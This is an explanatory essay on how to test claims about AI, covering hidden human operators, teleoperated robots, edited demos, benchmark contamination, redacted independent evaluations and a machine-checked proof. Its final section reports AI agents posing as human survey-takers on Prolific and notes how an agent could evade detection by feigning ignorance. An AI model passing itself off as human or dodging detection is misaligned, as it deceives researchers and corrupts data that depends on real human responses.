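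Someone who thinks that mathematical thought lies elsewhere could design a similar trial for it. Williams says that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be, and The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports Tao's view that they will have to decide which results matter. In the trial, a model and a group of specialists would each propose twenty conjectures in the same field. An organizer would mix the forty together, remove the names and publish the list. Five years later, referees who still don't know which are which would judge how much good mathematics each one led to. Before the list appears, everyone who cares about the outcome would write down what they would conclude about the model if its conjectures did as well as the specialists', and if they did worse.

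## Do exhibitors still hide people in machines or overstate what machines do?

Someone other than the model's developer would have to run such a trial, because developers are exhibitors too. They decide which results the public sees and how much of a system outsiders may examine. In recent years some companies have allegedly hidden workers behind their software, and others have said little about the people steering their robots. The public has also sometimes suspected that people were hidden behind a machine when there were none.

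### A shopping app and its call centre

In 2018 the entrepreneur Albert Saniger founded Nate, a New York company whose app promised to buy things from any online shop with a single tap. He told investors that AI chose the size, filled in the address and paid. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged him with fraud, alleging in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand. Saniger has pleaded not guilty.

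The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, also sued him. Its *Complaint* (2025) describes how he allegedly kept investors from noticing. An employee of one venture capital fund tried the app before the fund invested, and the purchase went through. When the employee asked how often a person had to step in, Saniger answered that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. He kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to complete any test purchase. He also gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers would promptly handle any orders those people placed later. The prosecutors say he restricted access within the company to the dashboard that displayed the automation rate and called the figures a trade secret.

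The fund's test purchase was weak evidence that the app was automated, because it would probably have succeeded with hidden workers too. Suppose the employee initially put the probability of automation at 50%, and that a purchase would succeed 95% of the time with automation and 90% of the time with hidden workers. One success would then raise the probability of automation only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

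A better test is one that software would pass and hidden workers would fail. Willis tested the chess-playing Turk this way by counting the turns of its key. For Nate, the obvious thing to test was speed, since Saniger had told another investor that an order took ten seconds on average. The investor could place fifty orders at once, using accounts that Nate couldn't connect with her, because of the VIP list. Ten workers who each need three minutes per order would take fifteen minutes to finish, while software that works as Saniger described could process the orders simultaneously in well under a minute. If real automation would pass this test 80% of the time and hidden workers 5%, a pass would raise the probability that the automation is real from 50% to 94%.

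Nate's customers received their trainers whether a person or a program had ordered them. Investors cared about the difference because software can handle a million more orders at little extra cost, while a call centre has to hire more people. It is also harder to keep a secret among hundreds of workers than with one hidden chess player. In June 2022 the news site The Information cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. The company failed to raise more money and closed the following January.

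The prosecutors say Saniger acquired some AI and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never could complete purchases consistently. In the autumn of 2021 Nate's engineers built "bots", simpler programs that work only on the websites they have been set up for, and these handled some of the orders. Saniger had told investors that such bots crash whenever a shop changes its design. *The First Real Test* (June 2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, called this the first case about a company's AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement.

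### The 700 engineers who weren't pretending

A more famous story about hidden workers was false. Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, sold an AI assistant called Natasha that was supposed to help customers create apps. After the company announced in May 2025 that it would file for bankruptcy, news sites reported that Natasha was really 700 engineers in India pretending to be an AI.

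*Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*, an article in The Pragmatic Engineer based on interviews with former employees, reports that about fifteen engineers had built a working code generator. It used language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to plan a piece of code, write tests for it and then write the code, which it submitted only if the tests passed. Builder.ai also paid for 500 to 1,000 outsourced developers in India, Vietnam, Romania and other countries, who built apps for its customers. The company didn't hide these developers, and its advertising in 2021 mentioned Natasha's "network of geeks".

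The employees feared that the story would harm their careers, which gave them a reason to defend the product. The newsletter's best argument, which doesn't depend on their word, is that a person posing as a chatbot can't take half an hour to reply. By 2024 the easiest way for 700 engineers to answer quickly enough would have been to ask a language model, in which case the company wouldn't have needed the engineers.

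The Financial Times traced the claim to a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no record as a reporter. A finance writer shared it with more than 500,000 followers, and many publications repeated it, including The Pragmatic Engineer, which then published the correction. The story was easy to believe partly because the Wall Street Journal had reported in 2019 that the same company, then called Engineer.ai, exaggerated how much of its work AI did. That report was a reason to examine the company's later product, but it was not evidence about how the product worked.

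The serious allegations against Builder.ai concern its accounts. Sun, Bergen and Purnell reported in *Builder.ai faked business with Indian firm VerSe to inflate sales, sources say* that the two companies had billed each other roughly equal amounts for years, often for services that neither provided. VerSe denies this. Builder.ai had estimated its 2024 revenue at $220 million and later cut that to about $55 million.

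The law firm Debevoise, in *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), noticed a similar confusion in another case. The US Justice Department publicly described the executives' alleged conduct as AI-enabled fraud, but the charges concerned sham transactions and false revenue and customer figures. A company can have working AI and false accounts, just as Vaucanson exhibited an automaton that really played the flute alongside a mechanical duck that didn't really digest its food.

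### Robots with someone at the controls

A person no longer has to hide inside a machine to operate it. The NESS's *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), which draws on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, distinguishes three ways to control a robot. A pre-programmed robot carries out a fixed series of movements, like a figure driven by a pinned cylinder. An autonomous robot works out its movements from what its sensors detect. A person steers a teleoperated robot from somewhere else. A robot can combine these methods, for instance by balancing on its own while a person controls its hands remotely.

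Tesla showed such a combination on 10 October 2024, at a film studio in Burbank, California. Its humanoid Optimus robots poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. According to people familiar with the event, cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), the robots walked without outside control, but employees elsewhere oversaw many of their interactions with guests. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had asked for the robots about three weeks earlier, which left too little time to prepare the software.

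Musk didn't mention the operators in his webcast, though one robot bartender told a guest that a human was assisting it. Musk told the crowd that Optimus could babysit, mow the lawn and fetch the groceries, and said, "Whatever you can think of, it will do." The investor Gene Munster wrote that he had been "fooled" but still thought the event gave a glimpse of what such products might do.

Munster had a point, because the robots' balance and hands were real engineering. But the guests were most impressed by how the robots dealt with people, which the robots needed human help to do. The demonstration was therefore decent evidence about the robots' bodies but poor evidence that they could babysit, which requires passing something close to Descartes's action test.

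After that, people were quick to suspect hidden operators. In December 2025, an Optimus robot handing out water bottles in Miami knocked some over, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that some viewers thought it was copying an operator pulling off a virtual-reality headset. Nobody outside Tesla knows what happened. Tesla has trained its robots on the movements of workers in headsets and motion-capture suits, so a robot with no operator might conceivably have learned the gesture from them.

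Musk has said that AI alone controlled the robot in other demonstrations, including a mock fight with the actor Jared Leto. Even if that is true, spectators would still need to know whether the robot was reacting to Leto or performing a practised sequence. They could have found out by asking Leto to do something unexpected.

The Norwegian-American company 1X is more open about its operators. Its household robot NEO went on sale in October 2025 for $20,000, or $499 a month. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it. For difficult chores, an employee wearing a headset sees through the robot's cameras and moves its body. On its website, 1X calls this "Scheduled Expert Mode" and says that an employee supervises the robot at agreed times and helps it learn new abilities.

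The arrangement was still in place a year later, when the Russian magazine Компьютерра reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (October 2026) that humanoids had finally reached people's homes with one awkward catch, the operator in the headset. Notebookcheck points out that the company's website shows NEO vacuuming, folding laundry and emptying the dishwasher, and that a person may still do some of this work.

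A buyer who reads the description knows about the operator, so this isn't a deception like the Turk. She may still worry about a stranger looking round her bedroom. She also needs to know what share of chores the robot finishes without help, which advertisements seldom include. If that share is one in ten rather than nine in ten, she is mostly hiring a cleaner who works by remote control, although the share may rise as the robot learns from the operators.

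### Artificial artificial intelligence

Amazon made a business of the hidden operator and named it after the chess player. Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, let companies send small jobs to people who worked from home. Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon, called it "artificial artificial intelligence". It worked roughly like this:

1. A company's software comes to something it can't do, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a cloud. It posts the photograph and a question on Amazon's site, with a price that may be only a few cents.
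2. A worker picks the job from a list and answers.
3. The company accepts the answer and pays, or rejects it and doesn't.
4. The software carries on with the answer as if it had worked it out for itself.

The companies knew they were buying human labour, but their customers often didn't, and the workers often didn't know who had hired them. Krista Pawloski, who started on MTurk in 2008, describes this in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, published by In These Times. Clients used pseudonyms, but after saying "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times, she was fairly sure which company wanted the recordings. She cites a 2016 Pew study that found that more than half of the workers earned less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Clients could also refuse to pay for finished work, and workers had little recourse.

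Over 500,000 people signed up to work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Krystal Kauffman, another former worker, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that many of them had disabilities or cared for relatives, and couldn't easily take other jobs. Amazon stopped accepting new customers in July 2026, announced the closure in late August and shut the site on 30 September. Kauffman objects that people who depended on the income had only a month's warning. Amazon gave no specific reason, but TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026) notes that the site had been losing business to newer companies that recruit people to train AI models.

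AI developers also trained their systems on much of the work done on Mechanical Turk, where workers tagged photographs, transcribed speech and marked violent videos. Pawloski concludes that there is nothing artificial about AI, because workers like her made it possible. She is right that the systems needed this labour and that the industry paid badly for it. But training a model is different from doing its work. When a trained model labels a new photograph, no worker looks at it.

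The workers also began to use the machines they had helped to train. TechSpot mentions a 2023 study in which 46% of workers used AI to do their tasks. That figure is the top of the study's range of 33% to 46%, and it applies only to summarizing medical abstracts. Even at 33%, a client who paid for human judgement could easily get a chatbot's instead.

### Cutting open the leg

On 5 November 2025 the Chinese car maker XPeng presented IRON, a humanoid robot that walked down a stage in Guangzhou like a fashion model. Many viewers insisted it was a woman in a costume. According to City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot*, the company's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, released a video of the robot's inner workings the next morning. At another live event that evening, staff switched the robot on and cut open the covering of one leg to expose the machinery.

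Some people still weren't convinced. Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot* reports a theory that the performer had a prosthetic leg. This was far-fetched, but the sceptics were right that the proof was incomplete. Cutting open the leg showed only what was inside it, just as opening one cupboard in the Turk's chest showed only what was in that part. XPeng could have addressed this by letting someone else choose where to cut.

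The cut also showed only that nobody was inside the robot, which was what viewers had questioned. Such a robot can still have an operator in the next room, or follow a walk that its engineers prepared in advance.

### Real machines in a flattering light

An exhibitor with a real machine can mislead people without hiding anyone. The truck company Nikola released a video of a prototype that seemed to drive along a road. The SEC said it was rolling downhill, Quinn Emanuel reports. Nikola paid a $125 million penalty without admitting or denying this. The advertising company Kubient told investors that its AI software prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products, but the SEC said it had analysed no actual data to support this. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty to related criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day.

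Exhibitors can also mislead viewers more subtly, through editing. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to chat about drawings and objects as a person moved them around. Google said in the video's description that it had shortened the delays and the answers, and later confirmed that it had shown the model still frames and typed its questions. The model could recognize the objects, but viewers thought they were seeing it follow live events. Builder.ai made a smaller edit in a 2024 demonstration of its code generator. The Pragmatic Engineer reported a cut just before the finished code appeared, and former engineers said that the system had run for several minutes during the cut. The code was genuine, but viewers couldn't tell how long it had taken to generate.

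Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, are meant to replace demonstrations with something more objective, but they can also go wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, has 500 problems from real software projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault and has to write a repair, which a program then tests. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct repairs.

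These faults push scores in opposite directions. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 100 of the 500 problems and can solve 60% of the other 400. It scores 100 + 240 = 340, or 68%, which overstates its ability. If the tests for 50 of the unseen problems also reject every correct repair, the model gets credit for 60% of only 350, or 210, and its score falls to 310, or 62%. That is close to its true ability only because the two errors happen to nearly cancel, and nobody can tell from the score how much is memory and how much is skill.

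Memorized answers resemble the stored replies in Ned Block's imaginary machine, except that nobody need have put them there on purpose. SWE-bench takes its problems from public software projects, so the fixes can end up in a model's training text. An honest company can therefore publish a misleading score. The remedy is to use problems whose answers haven't been published and have someone other than the developer run the test, as the organizers of First Proof did for mathematics.

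### Who may look inside?

Outsiders can test a model that the public can use, but they need the developer's permission to test one it keeps to itself or to find out how it made that model. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, the organization that measures models' time horizons, much the same access as employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

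On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal company data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

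The reason is plausible, because a description of how AI speeds up research would help competitors, and anyone who worries about the pace of AI has grounds to keep it from them. But the removals leave readers with METR's estimate and without most of the best evidence for it, and the company they are trying to assess chose what to remove. METR's staff saw far more than Maelzel's spectators, who never saw the whole of the Turk's chest at once.

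Readers do have some reason to trust METR, because it has contradicted its host. In a separate review, it concluded that a risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration. One expects an exhibitor to overstate, but an AI company can also have reasons to claim too little, since faster progress may oblige it to take stricter precautions.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The scope matters as much as the redactions, because an assessor can truthfully report finding no problems in what it was allowed to examine, even though there might be some elsewhere.

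Two additions would make such reports easier to believe. A second organization could examine the same withheld evidence and publish its own estimate before seeing the first. The company could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report, a short string of characters that anyone can compute from the text and that changes if any word changes. Once the evidence is too old to help a competitor, the company would release the full report, and readers could check it against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered it.

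### A proof that anyone can check

Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, released the proof on 20 November 2026. Nobody had to take his word for it, or Anthropic's, because the proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step:

1. The author states the theorem as a formula. For the Riemann hypothesis it amounts to this: if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.
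2. The author supplies the proof, and Lean breaks it down into very small steps, each of which applies one of a few fixed logical rules.
3. A fairly short program called the kernel checks the steps one by one. If any of them fails, it rejects the proof.
4. Anyone can repeat the check on another computer, or write a different checking program and compare the results.

People still have to confirm that the formula says what it should and that the author hasn't slipped in an extra assumption, but they need to check only a tiny part of the text to do so. The original proof had 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without sleep. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that the Lean community certified it the day after its release, following several independent checks. A version with only 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November.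 In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions, along with a more general result about a related family of functions.

The kernel checks the theorem and would accept the same lines from a person, a program or a person hidden behind a program. Readers rely on Alpöge's account of how the work was divided, in which he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Still, a secret human author is very hard to believe. The Turk needed an operator who could play chess, and Europe had plenty of good players. A hidden operator for this proof would have had to solve a problem that had defeated mathematicians since 1859 and then let someone else take the credit.

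The same reasoning works for other claims. The more a machine exceeds human ability or speed, the less a hidden person can explain its performance. This reasoning can't rule out a hidden person behind a household robot, because almost anyone can do chores such as emptying a dishwasher.

Few claims about AI can be certified this way. "The real part of s is 1/2" has an exact meaning, and a machine can check an argument for it. No one has a formula for "this robot can look after your children" or "this model is safe", so people still depend on tests and on whoever runs them.

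### The cost of disbelief

Discounting every claim about AI because of cases like Nate and Optimus would have led to large errors over the past two years. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting other events. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The leaders of AI companies, who had the most to gain from exaggeration, were only slightly too optimistic.

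Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. Models reached 94% by September.

These results are a limited guide to whom to believe. They come from a single period of fast progress, so a forecaster who was too cautious about one question was likely to be too cautious about most of them. Next time, the optimists could all be wrong. Benchmark scores also have the weaknesses already described, although revenue doesn't. But the gap between an expected score of 32% and an actual score of 94% is too large for a few leaked problems to explain.

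Todd's finding is compatible with the frauds because the two concern different claims. Outsiders can follow the trend behind a company leader's prediction of where the whole field will be in two years, but only a founder's staff can see whether his app did what he says it did yesterday. Investors could have expected rapid progress in AI and still insisted on testing Nate. In Baltimore, Robert Gilmor mistakenly judged the chess player by the quality of Maelzel's other machines instead.

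Another drawback of blanket disbelief is that evidence can't correct it. Someone who thinks every demonstration is a trick will dismiss a test that rules out hidden operators as readily as one that uses them. By contrast, visitors who doubted Vaucanson's flute player could settle the matter by handing it another flute.

### Machines that pose as people

In The Straits Times' *AI and the new Mechanical Turk* (2026), the journalist Sarah O'Connor writes that the era of humans pretending to be machines is over and the era of machines pretending to be humans has begun. The first claim is premature, since people in headsets were still operating household robots three months later. Her evidence for the second claim is strong. Some of the people who answer paid surveys on websites such as Prolific now paste in text from ChatGPT or have an AI agent complete the whole survey.

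This affects research on AI too. Jones and Bergen recruited some of the participants for their Turing test through Prolific. In any such test, a participant who secretly pastes in a chatbot's replies no longer provides the human comparison the researchers need.

Prolific has tried several ways to detect the agents, including tracking the cursor, which people apparently move more erratically than agents do. It has also tried what O'Connor calls a "reverse shibboleth", a question that a person shouldn't be able to answer but an AI agent probably can, such as a request to translate a sentence into a dead language. Descartes expected to recognize a machine by its failures, whereas this method detects an agent when it answers correctly, much as being too good at arithmetic would expose a machine in Turing's game. The method won't work on an agent whose user tells it to say it doesn't know the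 answer.

Tests like these also wrongly flag some people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 survey participants are agents, and a test flags 90% of agents and 2% of people. It will flag 45 agents and 19 of the 950 people, so about three in ten of the flagged participants will be human.
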